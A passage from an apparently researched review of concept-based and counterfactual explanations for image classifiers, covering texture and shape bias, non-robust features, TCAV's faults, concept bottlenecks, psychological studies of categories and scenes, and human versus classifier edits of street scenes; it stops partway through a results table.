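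The same idea would work for repainted photographs. In the street scene, one could repaint a car-sized patch of empty road and run the classifier again. If that flipped the label about as often as removing the car did, the car would no longer be a good explanation. Shetty and colleagues defend their results similarly, noting that removing an object usually affected only a few specific classes, whereas repainting artefacts should have affected the network whichever object was removed. This is good evidence against a general reaction to repainting, although some objects may be harder to paint over than others.

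The researchers also checked their findings on unedited photographs. Their network marked out roads with an overlap score of 0.86 (1 is a perfect match) in photographs with cars, but only 0.68 in those without. Photographs without cars may be harder for other reasons. But after they retrained the network on edited images, its score on photographs without cars rose to 0.72, while its score on those with cars stayed at 0.86. So the weakness they had found through the edits also affected real scenes, and retraining reduced it.

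Better image editors should remove some of the remaining problems. V-CECE used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022. The 2024 version of GIFT used two later Stable Diffusion models, and Zablocki and colleagues warned that editors of that generation could fail at instructions such as moving the red car on the right of a black truck to the left. Newer image models, such as Qwen-Image and OmniGen2, appeared in 2025. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) cites both and extends counterfactual tests to explanations from vision-language models.

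A more realistic edit isn't necessarily more precise. An editor trained on photographs in which grey hair and wrinkles often appear together may add both, and a realistic wrinkle is harder to notice than a smudge. A mask that confines the edit to the hair would keep the wrinkles out, but the editor could still make the hair thinner as well as grey.

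## The case against concepts as the unit of explanation

Painting a bed out of a photograph removes the concept "bed", but also the weave of the fabric, some long horizontal edges and patterns too faint for people to see. If the classifier responds to one of those instead, the edit changes the label even though the classifier didn't recognise the bed. Sceptics suspect that this happens often, because training favours any feature that separates the classes, whether or not it has a name. Much of their evidence dates from 2018 and 2019, and newer models have weakened some of it.

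### Recognition from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a network that never combines the parts of an object into a whole. It scores each small square patch of an image for every class and averages the scores, so the positions of the patches have no effect. Brendel and Bethge tested it on 224 × 224 pixel images from ImageNet, a standard test set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the right class was among BagNet's top five for 87.6% of images. With 17 × 17 patches, the figure was 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012.

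Because the classifier averages evidence across patches, it is easy to trace which patches produced a label. The decisive patches for the tench often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for photographs. The classifier identified book jackets by their text, which led it to confuse them with printed T-shirts. Five unconnected wheels give this kind of classifier stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one does. An explanation that describes how the parts fit together, as a scene graph does, would therefore be false for this classifier.

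BagNet shows only that a network can do well without overall shape. To test whether ordinary networks work this way, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs so that the local patterns survived but their arrangement didn't. The accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder. In VGG-16, patches more than about 30 pixels apart also had little effect on each other's contribution to the score. Such patches interacted more in deeper, more accurate networks, so the finding applies best to older designs.

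The fingers example also supports a milder conclusion than the one sceptics draw. "Fingers" is an ordinary concept, so a vocabulary that included hands could have exposed the shortcut, although a list of fish parts would have missed it.

### Texture against shape

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw an image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. If such a network recognises cats mainly by their fur, an explanation that lists ears, whiskers and a tail describes how people recognise cats rather than how the network does.

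The training images were largely the cause. Geirhos and colleagues redrew ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. After training on these images, the same ResNet-50 architecture classified by shape 81% of the time.

Later researchers found faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture signal. People also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the networks' shape scores, although the shapes were the same.

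Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in images from the test. Their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score also doesn't show how many of the shapes and textures a network recognises. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

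Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts an object's overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. The figures show how much of their original accuracy 20 people and several networks kept:

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
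|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on the shapes of parts than on texture, which suits concept edits better because people have names for many parts. Better training closed much of the gap with people, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to them. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that adding language to the training made models rely less on texture and more on shape. But the table doesn't show that CLIP uses the same concepts as people, because two systems can lose the same amount of accuracy for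 different reasons and the shuffled squares introduce edges of their own.

The features a classifier relies on also vary with the kind of image it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. An object vocabulary that works for photographs of bedrooms may describe those classifiers badly.

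### Useful features that people can't see

Texture is at least visible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers also use patterns that people can't perceive. They treat a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

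$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish these features from robust ones, because it only lowers the error on unaltered images. On this account, an adversarial example works by changing features that really predict the class.

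To test the idea, the researchers trained new networks on pictures that look mislabelled. They took a picture of a dog, for example, altered it imperceptibly until an existing classifier labelled it "cat", and saved it as a cat. In one version they chose each new label at random. In the other, every class always received the same wrong label, so that all dogs became cats. They then tested the new networks on ordinary, correctly labelled images:

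| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class given a fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. In the last row, a network that learned the visible features of the training pictures would label dogs "cat" and fail the test, so the actual network's correct answers must come from the invisible alterations. Another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that a little visible information may have leaked into the training pictures in the random version.

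Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on patterns invisible to people, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is the sceptics' best argument against concept edits, because it applies even when an edit is actually made. Removing a car from an image also removes any invisible patterns that the classifier associates with cars.

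The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, however. It shows that invisible features are enough for a fair amount of accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much a normally trained classifier relies on them when the visible features support the same label. Some of the invisible features may also be less foreign to people than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features occur together with robust ones inside a network and may be easier to interpret than their noisy appearance suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

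### TCAV, an early global concept score

The earliest widely used global score for named concepts looks inside the network and leaves the image alone. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called it Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To measure how much stripes matter to the label "zebra", it first finds a direction *v* for "striped" in one layer, *l*. It does this as Abid and colleagues later did, with a linear classifier that separates striped things from other pictures, here random ones. For each zebra picture *x*, the method then calculates how the "zebra" score would respond to a tiny step in that direction:

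$$S(x) = \nabla h_l\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here *f*<sub>l</sub> turns the picture into its representation in layer *l*, and *h*<sub>l</sub> turns that representation into the "zebra" score.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the response is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_{\text{zebra}} : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_{\text{zebra}}|}$$

Any two sets of pictures yield some direction, even if the pictures within each set have nothing in common. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

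"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV scores on networks trained with captions printed in the pictures, such as the word "cab" under a taxi. Some captions were wrong, so a network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. Removing the captions showed which it used, and the TCAV scores closely matched that result. When 50 people tried to work out from saliency maps which one a network used, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

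In a medical test, TCAV scored a type of aneurysm as important to the model's predictions of mild diabetic eye disease, although doctors associate that aneurysm with a more severe stage. The model often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, so the score pointed to a plausible cause of this error.

### Faults in concept directions

TCAV's scores can also be badly wrong. In one case, it gave colour the highest possible importance in a network that ignored colour. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three reasons for such errors, partly with artificial pictures of coloured, patterned shapes for which they knew the correct answer.

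The score depends on the layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another, although both layers clearly represented crosses. Nicolson and colleagues proved that directions in two layers can have the same effect on every image only if the computation between the layers has a very particular form, which is unlikely in real networks. Complete contradictions were rare, though. On a scale from 0 (an even split between layers) to 1 (all layers agree on the direction of the influence), a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 0.87, and about one score in seven was 0.5 or lower.

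A direction can also mix related concepts. In one set of training pictures, the only red shapes were triangles. TCAV rated "red" as important for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and triangles. The network had classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably wasn't using red. The direction for "red" had come to resemble the direction for "triangle". Directions found without a concept vocabulary can mix concepts too, as the global direction for age did.

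The third problem is that a concept's direction can also encode position. If the example pictures happen to show stripes on the left, the direction may represent "stripes on the left" even though it is labelled "stripes". For the class "striped triangles on the left", directions learned from examples with stripes on the left scored high, while those learned from examples with stripes on the right often had no significant score. Someone who knows about this effect can use it to check whether a classifier depends on position.

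These faults can be hard to repair. In a test on a skin-cancer classifier, the linear classifiers used to tell pictures of a medical concept from random pictures were only 50% to 65% accurate. When Nicolson and colleagues replaced the random pictures with pictures that lacked the concept, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the directions for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other direction. The researchers concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts. They don't recommend abandoning concept directions, but they advise users to test several layers, compare related concepts and check for an effect of position.

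### The choice of concepts and pictures

The pictures used to define the concepts can change the explanation even when the classifier stays the same. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene classifier twice, once with object labels from the ADE20k dataset and once with labels from Pascal. A simple statistical method explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also among the main concepts for cornfields. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

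TCAV's directions for the same 32 concepts also differed greatly between the two datasets, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The Athens group's concept edits could likewise depend on the dataset used. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a classifier with pictures that resemble its training data.

They also questioned whether a classifier could be using the concepts used to explain its decisions. If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet, toilets should be easier to recognise than bathrooms. On a 0% to 100% scale of recognition accuracy, bathrooms scored 43.3%, toilets 39.9%, showers 18.8% and bathtubs 11.1%. Across the collection, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For the CUB birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

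These figures make a simple chain from "toilet" to "bathroom" less plausible, but they don't rule it out. The concept scores came from simple linear models on top of a fixed network, whereas the scene classifier was fully trained on its own task. Several weak signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub could also add up to strong evidence of a bathroom.

Even a correct list of concepts can be too long to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts appeared in a picture and then choose which of four scenes the model had predicted. The concept lists came with weights for each scene, and a comparison group saw example pictures instead:

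| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept lists, the last column shows the accuracy obtained by applying the weights to the concepts people had marked. The lists were barely better than examples and took longer. Most participants (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues treat 32 as the upper limit. V-CECE usually needed two or three edits on Visual Genome, well below that limit, but a global ranking of every object in a dataset may exceed it.

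### Models that are interpretable by construction

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its user can't easily tell when. Rudin also denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate.

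This argument is stronger against a global ranking, which has to leave things out, than against a single tested edit. The statement "Removing this car changes the label on this photograph" can be exactly true even if nobody understands the model. Replacing the model also has a drawback for anyone who already has one that works well, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues note.

A concept bottleneck model is designed to have a built-in explanation. It first predicts a list of concepts, such as "striped wing" and "yellow beak", and then computes the label from those predictions alone. Someone can change "striped wing" from yes to no and see the effect on the label without editing the image.

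The weakness of concept bottlenecks is leakage, in which the concept predictions carry information that their names don't describe. The predictions are numbers rather than yes or no answers, so a bottleneck could give "striped wing" 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. A reader takes both to mean that the wing is striped, but the final step can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result in which models with random words in place of the concepts reached similar accuracy. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a bottleneck uses its concepts as labelled. One remedy is to limit how many concepts can contribute to each decision, which leaves less room for hidden information.

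### Concepts inside the network

Defenders of concepts reply that networks learn some concepts without being taught them. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that a network trained to name scenes, without any object labels, had developed units that responded to particular objects. In 2020, David Bau and colleagues found that switching off a small set of such units made a network worse at recognizing particular scenes, which is evidence that the network used them.

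The names of the units are less certain. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units of their scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 of them received very different names. One was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Most of the others received the same or similar names, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

Edits to a network's representation can also work as the concept's name predicts, as when replacing the road in a "driveway" photograph with a building changed the label to "apartment building". *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* suggests why the directions used by TCAV often do worse. It distinguishes the direction that best *detects* a concept from the one along which the network *writes* it. Suppose a representation has two numbers:

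$$x = \alpha\,(1, 0) + \beta\,(1, 1)$$

Suppose a picture is represented by two numbers, α + β and β, where α is the strength of the concept and β is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second number from the first gives α, so the direction for detecting the concept is (1, −1). The direction for adding more of the concept is (1, 0), because moving along (1, −1) would raise α by 2 but also lower β by 1. TCAV learns its direction by separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, so it finds the direction for detection. Some of the faults may therefore come from the choice of direction and not from the use of concepts.

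De Santis and colleagues answer the sceptics by taking the vocabulary from the classifier. A sparse autoencoder splits the classifier's representation into components, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 names each one after comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that don't. The researchers treat the name as a hypothesis. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present, and a new bottleneck model learns from those labels to predict the concept. Bottleneck models trained this way were more accurate than earlier ones with the same limit on the number of concepts per decision.

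This makes the vocabulary less likely to leave out something important, such as the fingers around the tench. But every component that survives the initial filtering gets a name, even if it matches nothing people recognise. The result is also a new classifier that approximates the old one. If the old classifier used a pattern people can't see and the new one uses "fingers" instead, the explanation is true only of the new one.

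## Do people tell categories apart by objects and attributes?

Concept edits rely on the assumption that people tell categories apart by things they could list. "Remove the bed" is a good account of what separates bedrooms from other rooms only if people tell rooms apart this way. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, first with everyday objects and later with photographs of whole scenes.

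### Family resemblance

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things a word refers to can resemble each other as relatives do. Each shares features with some of the others, but few or no features are common to all. On the traditional view, by contrast, a category has a definition, and everything that fits it belongs equally. A concept edit would then be easy to find, because removing any defining feature would take a thing out of the category.

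Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested this idea by asking 400 students to list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. They weighted each attribute by the number of things in the category that had it, then added up the weights for each thing, so a vehicle scored high if it had many attributes that were common among vehicles. Ranking the members of each category by score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by other people's ratings of how typical they were, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

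Four of the six categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) shared two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has common features because they think of its best examples.

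Typical members also have less in common with neighbouring categories. Among 15 pictures of chairs, those that shared more attributes with sofas, stools and cushions seemed less typical (a correlation of −0.67). For cars compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the correlation was −0.86.

To test whether shared attributes cause these effects, Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings. Students learning one set made an average of 2.8 errors on the strings that shared the most letters with the rest of their category, and 5.5 on those that shared the fewest. In another experiment, errors rose from 7.1 to 12.6 as strings shared more letters with the opposing category.

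These results support describing categories by attributes, but they also make it harder to say where one category ends. If no single attribute is essential, removing one usually makes an item a less typical member of its category rather than moving it to another. A classifier switches labels at a definite point, but people may not. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple – fruit", twice. They agreed about clear cases, such as chairs as furniture, but for doubtful ones, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers.

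### The contrast model

Concept edits need a measure of how far apart two images are. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Amos Tversky proposed such a measure for human judgements. If *A* and *B* are the sets of features of two things *a* and *b*, their similarity is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

The first term covers the features that *a* and *b* share, the second covers those that only *a* has, and the third covers those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β set how much each term counts.

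Tversky illustrates the idea with block letters whose features are their straight lines. E has four lines, F has three and I has one. If every line counts equally and all three weights are 1, the similarities are:

| Letters | Shared lines | Lines only in the first | Lines only in the second | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E and I | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| F and I | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

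E is more like F than like I, and I is more like F than like E.

Setting θ to 0 and the other two weights to 1 leaves only the differences. The result is the negative of a simple edit distance in which every insertion or deletion adds 1. The Athens group's first method also ignores shared concepts, but it allows replacements.

People do take shared features into account. In one of Tversky's experiments, 48 people rated the similarity of 12 vehicles in pairs, and 40 others listed the vehicles' features. The ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the number of shared features, but only −0.36 with the number of unshared features. The two counts combined had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, which rose to 0.87 when Tversky also considered how many people mentioned each feature and how many vehicles had it.

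This matters more for choosing a comparison image than for describing how it differs. Tversky found that people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference. For example, 67% of one group thought West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70% of another group thought the two Germanys were more different. An edit distance may therefore list sensible differences between two kitchens even if people would pick another kitchen as the closest match.

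How similar two things seem to people also depends on the direction of the comparison. Tversky and Yoav Cohen briefly showed 32 people pairs of letters, one of which served as a fixed standard. People mistook the two for the same letter 17.1% of the time when the standard had all the other letter's lines plus extra ones, but 12.4% when the standard was the simpler letter. By default, the Athens group's distance is the same in both directions.

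People's similarity judgments also depend on the alternatives. When people chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky's explanation is that a feature counts for more when it helps sort the items into groups. Similarly, a bed may be decisive for telling bedrooms from kitchens but nearly useless for telling bedrooms from hotel rooms. The path length between two words in WordNet doesn't change with the categories being compared.

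Later researchers questioned whether lists of features are the right starting point. Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Splitting the Differences*, propose that people first line up the structures of two things, then distinguish differences that relate to the common structure from those that don't. A car and a motorcycle both have wheels, so having four instead of two is a difference of the first kind. The boot, which only the car has, is closer to the second. Replacing a concept roughly corresponds to the first kind and inserting or deleting one to the second, but a plain list doesn't show which things line up. Every explanation dataset also fixes its features in advance, but *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging similarity in the first place, so nobody can fix them in advance or independently of context.

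Even Tversky warned that an adequate description of a letter, a face or another visual form must include properties of the whole, such as symmetry, as well as the parts. Tversky also warned that people may mention a feature often because it is easy to name, even if it has little effect on their judgement, and this warning applies to most studies of this kind.

### Parts and the level of a category

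The same object can be called a vehicle, a car or a two-door car. Psychologists call the middle level, which includes "car", "chair" and "bird", the basic level. People usually name things at this level, and children learn these words first. In *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (1984), Barbara Tversky and Kathleen Hemenway investigated what makes this level special.

They started with lists of attributes that people had given for objects at all three levels, and separated parts, such as "legs" and "handle", from other attributes, such as "loud" and "you eat on it". Parts made up 20% of the attributes at the general level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the most specific level. Participants strongly tended to mention parts first for basic-level plants and animals, but not for the general categories "plant" and "animal".

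Tversky and Hemenway then counted how many categories shared each attribute. A low number means that the attribute helps to tell the categories apart:

| Categories compared | Median number that share a part | Median number that share another attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 vehicles, at the basic level | 3 | 6 |
| 20 animals, at the basic level | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10 kinds of table | 9 | 2 |
| 10 kinds of bird | 10 | 2 |
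| 10 kinds of tree | 3 | 3 |

Parts distinguish basic-level categories from one another. More specific categories mostly share the same parts and differ in other ways, although kinds of tree are an exception. Robins and owls both have beaks, for example, so adding or removing a beak can't express the difference between them.

Some of those other differences are variations in the parts themselves. When people listed attributes of specific plants and animals, they used an adjective for 34% of the parts they mentioned, as in "red petals", compared with 10% at the basic level. In the lists for kinds of bird, a described part typically applied to only 2 of the 10 kinds. This supports recording the colour, shape and pattern of each part, as the CUB annotations do. But 75% of all the attributes listed for the specific flowers, trees, birds and fish weren't parts at all. Some of these, such as "lives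 in water", may not be visible in a photograph.

The participants, mostly students, responded to words, so the lists reflect what people know and choose to mention rather than what they see. People listed fewer parts for "desk lamp" than for "lamp", although they knew that a desk lamp has the same parts. Tversky and Hemenway conclude that people mention whatever distinguishes a thing from the alternatives they have in mind. Such lists are therefore a reasonable model for an explanation, which also has to contrast one class with another.

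Tversky and Hemenway also point out that an object's parts are arranged in a particular way, and that this arrangement largely determines the object's shape. A part often has a use as well. A seat, for example, is a flat surface of a certain height and also something to sit on. Arrangement and use are important for scenes.

### Scenes as wholes

People seem able to recognise many scenes without first identifying the objects in them, even though a kitchen has an oven and a sink much as a chair has legs and a seat. *Biologically Inspired Scene Context for Object Detection Using a Single Instance* reviews experiments in which people recognised a scene's category and a few of its objects in under 200 milliseconds. It also reports that one can infer the category of most real scenes from their spatial layout.

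Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba built this idea into a model in 2001. They described a scene by its "spatial envelope", meaning its overall properties, such as how open, natural or rough it is. A beach is open and natural, while a street between tall buildings is neither. According to *Category systems for real-world scenes*, the model was meant to distinguish eight basic-level categories. In 2009, Michelle Greene and Oliva reported that people find it easier to tell whether a scene is urban or natural than whether it is, say, a beach or a highway. *Preliminary Evidence for Global Properties in Human Listeners During Natural Auditory Scene* cites their work as evidence that such properties let people recognise scenes rapidly, even without recognising individual objects.

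Objects may still matter, because the property that people notice first may not be the one that determines the category. Recordings of brain activity also suggest that category isn't just a by-product of layout. *Spatiotemporal cortical dynamics for visual scene processing as revealed by EEG decoding* describes a network trained to identify scenes from people's brain waves. Signals from the front and upper part of the head helped the network identify the category, whereas it identified global properties such as naturalness mostly from signals at the back of the head. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* argues that human scene perception relies on something between local detail and overall layout, since people remember rich details of thousands of scenes after a brief look.

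### What people can do in a scene

People can cook in any kitchen, even though kitchens vary greatly in their objects and layout. Greene, Baldassano and colleagues (2016), in *Visual scenes are categorized by function*, tested whether the actions a scene allows explain how people group scenes. Across five million trials, observers decided whether two pictures belonged to the same category, which gave the researchers a distance between each pair of 311 categories. They then tried to predict these distances from the actions each kind of scene allows, from its objects, from its overall layout and from features that computer-vision systems had learned.

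The functions captured 85.5% of the variation that all the models together could explain. Nearly half of the explained variation was captured only by functions, more than a third by both functions and at least one rival model, and the remaining 14.5% only by the rivals. So objects can predict a scene's category fairly well, but mostly where they also indicate what people do there.

There are two reasons for caution. *Category systems for real-world scenes* points out that actions need objects to act on or spaces to act in, so a person has to extract these first. *The role of anchor objects in scene function understanding* (Müller Karoza, Wiesmann and Võ, 2025) treats objects as one possible source of information about actions. A bed may matter because people can sleep on it, in which case "remove the bed" and "make it impossible to sleep here" describe the same change.

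The other reason is that the categories differ in breadth. Oliva and Torralba designed their model for eight broad categories, but Greene and colleagues tested models of this kind on 311 narrow ones. *Category systems for real-world scenes* suggests that simple visual properties may be more useful for broad categories, and functions more useful for narrow ones.

*Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, a follow-up study with brain scans, suggests that the match between the function model and brain activity may partly reflect a response to bodies or movement. In the brain regions where the model matched, most of the categories that stood out had pictures of people performing actions. The researchers noticed this only after the analysis, and it concerns the brain scans, not the judgements from 2016.

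### Edits that people make themselves

All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody in these studies had to change one category into another. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) gave people that task in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*. Their participants drew their own edits, whereas the volunteers in the V-CECE survey judged edits that an algorithm had chosen.

The researchers trained one convolutional network on handwritten digits and another on quick doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. They selected 50 digits and 30 doodles that the networks had mislabelled. Participants saw each picture with its correct label and the network's label, and could add or erase pixels "to help the program correctly label the image". Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and five edited the doodles as a pilot. The researchers told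 half of the digit group to make the smallest possible changes.

Four algorithms then produced counterfactuals for the same pictures. Min-Edit is the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed. CEM-PN and VLK are also designed to keep the result realistic, and VLK moves it closer to typical members of the target class. Revise searches the latent codes of a generative model, so it can redraw the whole picture.

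People changed the digits far more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did. The instruction to make small changes reduced the size of people's edits, but not to the level of those three methods. Only Revise made changes of a similar or larger size. People's versions also convinced the classifier most. The figures show its average confidence in the correct label over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off:

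| Source of the edit | Digits | Doodles |
|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 |

One network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the algorithms that produced an answer made almost invisible changes to a few pixels. When an unfinished pizza was also mistaken for a mushroom, people drew the missing parts. Overall, people added pixels more often than they removed them.

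Delaney and colleagues conclude that people look for the smallest difference in meaning rather than in pixels, and aim for a typical member of the target class. Looking for the smallest difference in meaning favours concept edits, since adding rotor blades changes many pixels but counts as a single insertion. However, the researchers didn't count concept edits, so they didn't show that people make as few as possible. Aiming for a typical member fits V-CECE less well, because it stops at the first edit that flips the label, whereas people may continue until the picture is a good example of its new class.

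The task may have encouraged participants to keep editing. They were helping a program, and the editing tool didn't show them when its answer would change, so a clear, typical drawing was the safest choice. Delaney and colleagues later proposed that different "explanation goals" account for the gap between people and algorithms. They also averaged all the participants' versions of each picture before comparing the result with the algorithms' output. Averaging may have made the human versions look more typical by smoothing out individual quirks, but it can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, because an average drawing is never further from the original than the individual drawings are on average.

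### Which categories suit object edits

Object and part edits suit basic-level categories best. Adding rotor blades to a doodle, or a back to a stool, changes the kind of feature people list when they tell such categories apart.

For bird species, the edit has to change an attribute of a part, as the graph method's edit to the auklet's beak did. A list of only "beak", "wing" and "tail" would be the same for both auklets. Even a detailed description of the parts leaves out size, posture and habitat.

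For rooms, an edit probably matches the human distinction when one object, such as a bed or a bath, largely determines what the room is for. It works less well for a dining room and a meeting room, which may both contain a table and eight chairs. Outdoor scenes, such as a narrow valley and an open plain, can differ almost entirely in layout, so no single object distinguishes them.

In traffic, "stop" and "move" are actions, so the category depends on what the driver can safely do. Removing the car ahead fits the human distinction because it clears the lane. Moving it to the kerb would clear the lane just as well, but a plain list would miss that edit, as it would miss OCTET's. Scene graphs can record the difference if their relations include which lane a car is in, but not if they include only "car – on – road".

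## Do classifiers change their answer at the same edit as people?

V-CECE lets researchers compare people and classifiers on the same series of edited street scenes. Spanos and colleagues showed 31 volunteers photographs labelled "stop", each followed by the numbered edits that V-CECE had made for one of the classifiers. The volunteers marked the step at which they thought the label should change, or chose "None of the above" if they thought it never should. They also judged whether the final image had severe visual defects.

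The researchers tested four conventional classifiers and three LVLMs. ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and DenseNet are convolutional networks, and Swin is a vision transformer. The LVLMs were all Claude models. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran both with and without "thinking", a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The averages for the images in the survey were:

| Classifier | Edits until the classifier changed its label | Edits until people would have changed it |
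|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 |
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 |
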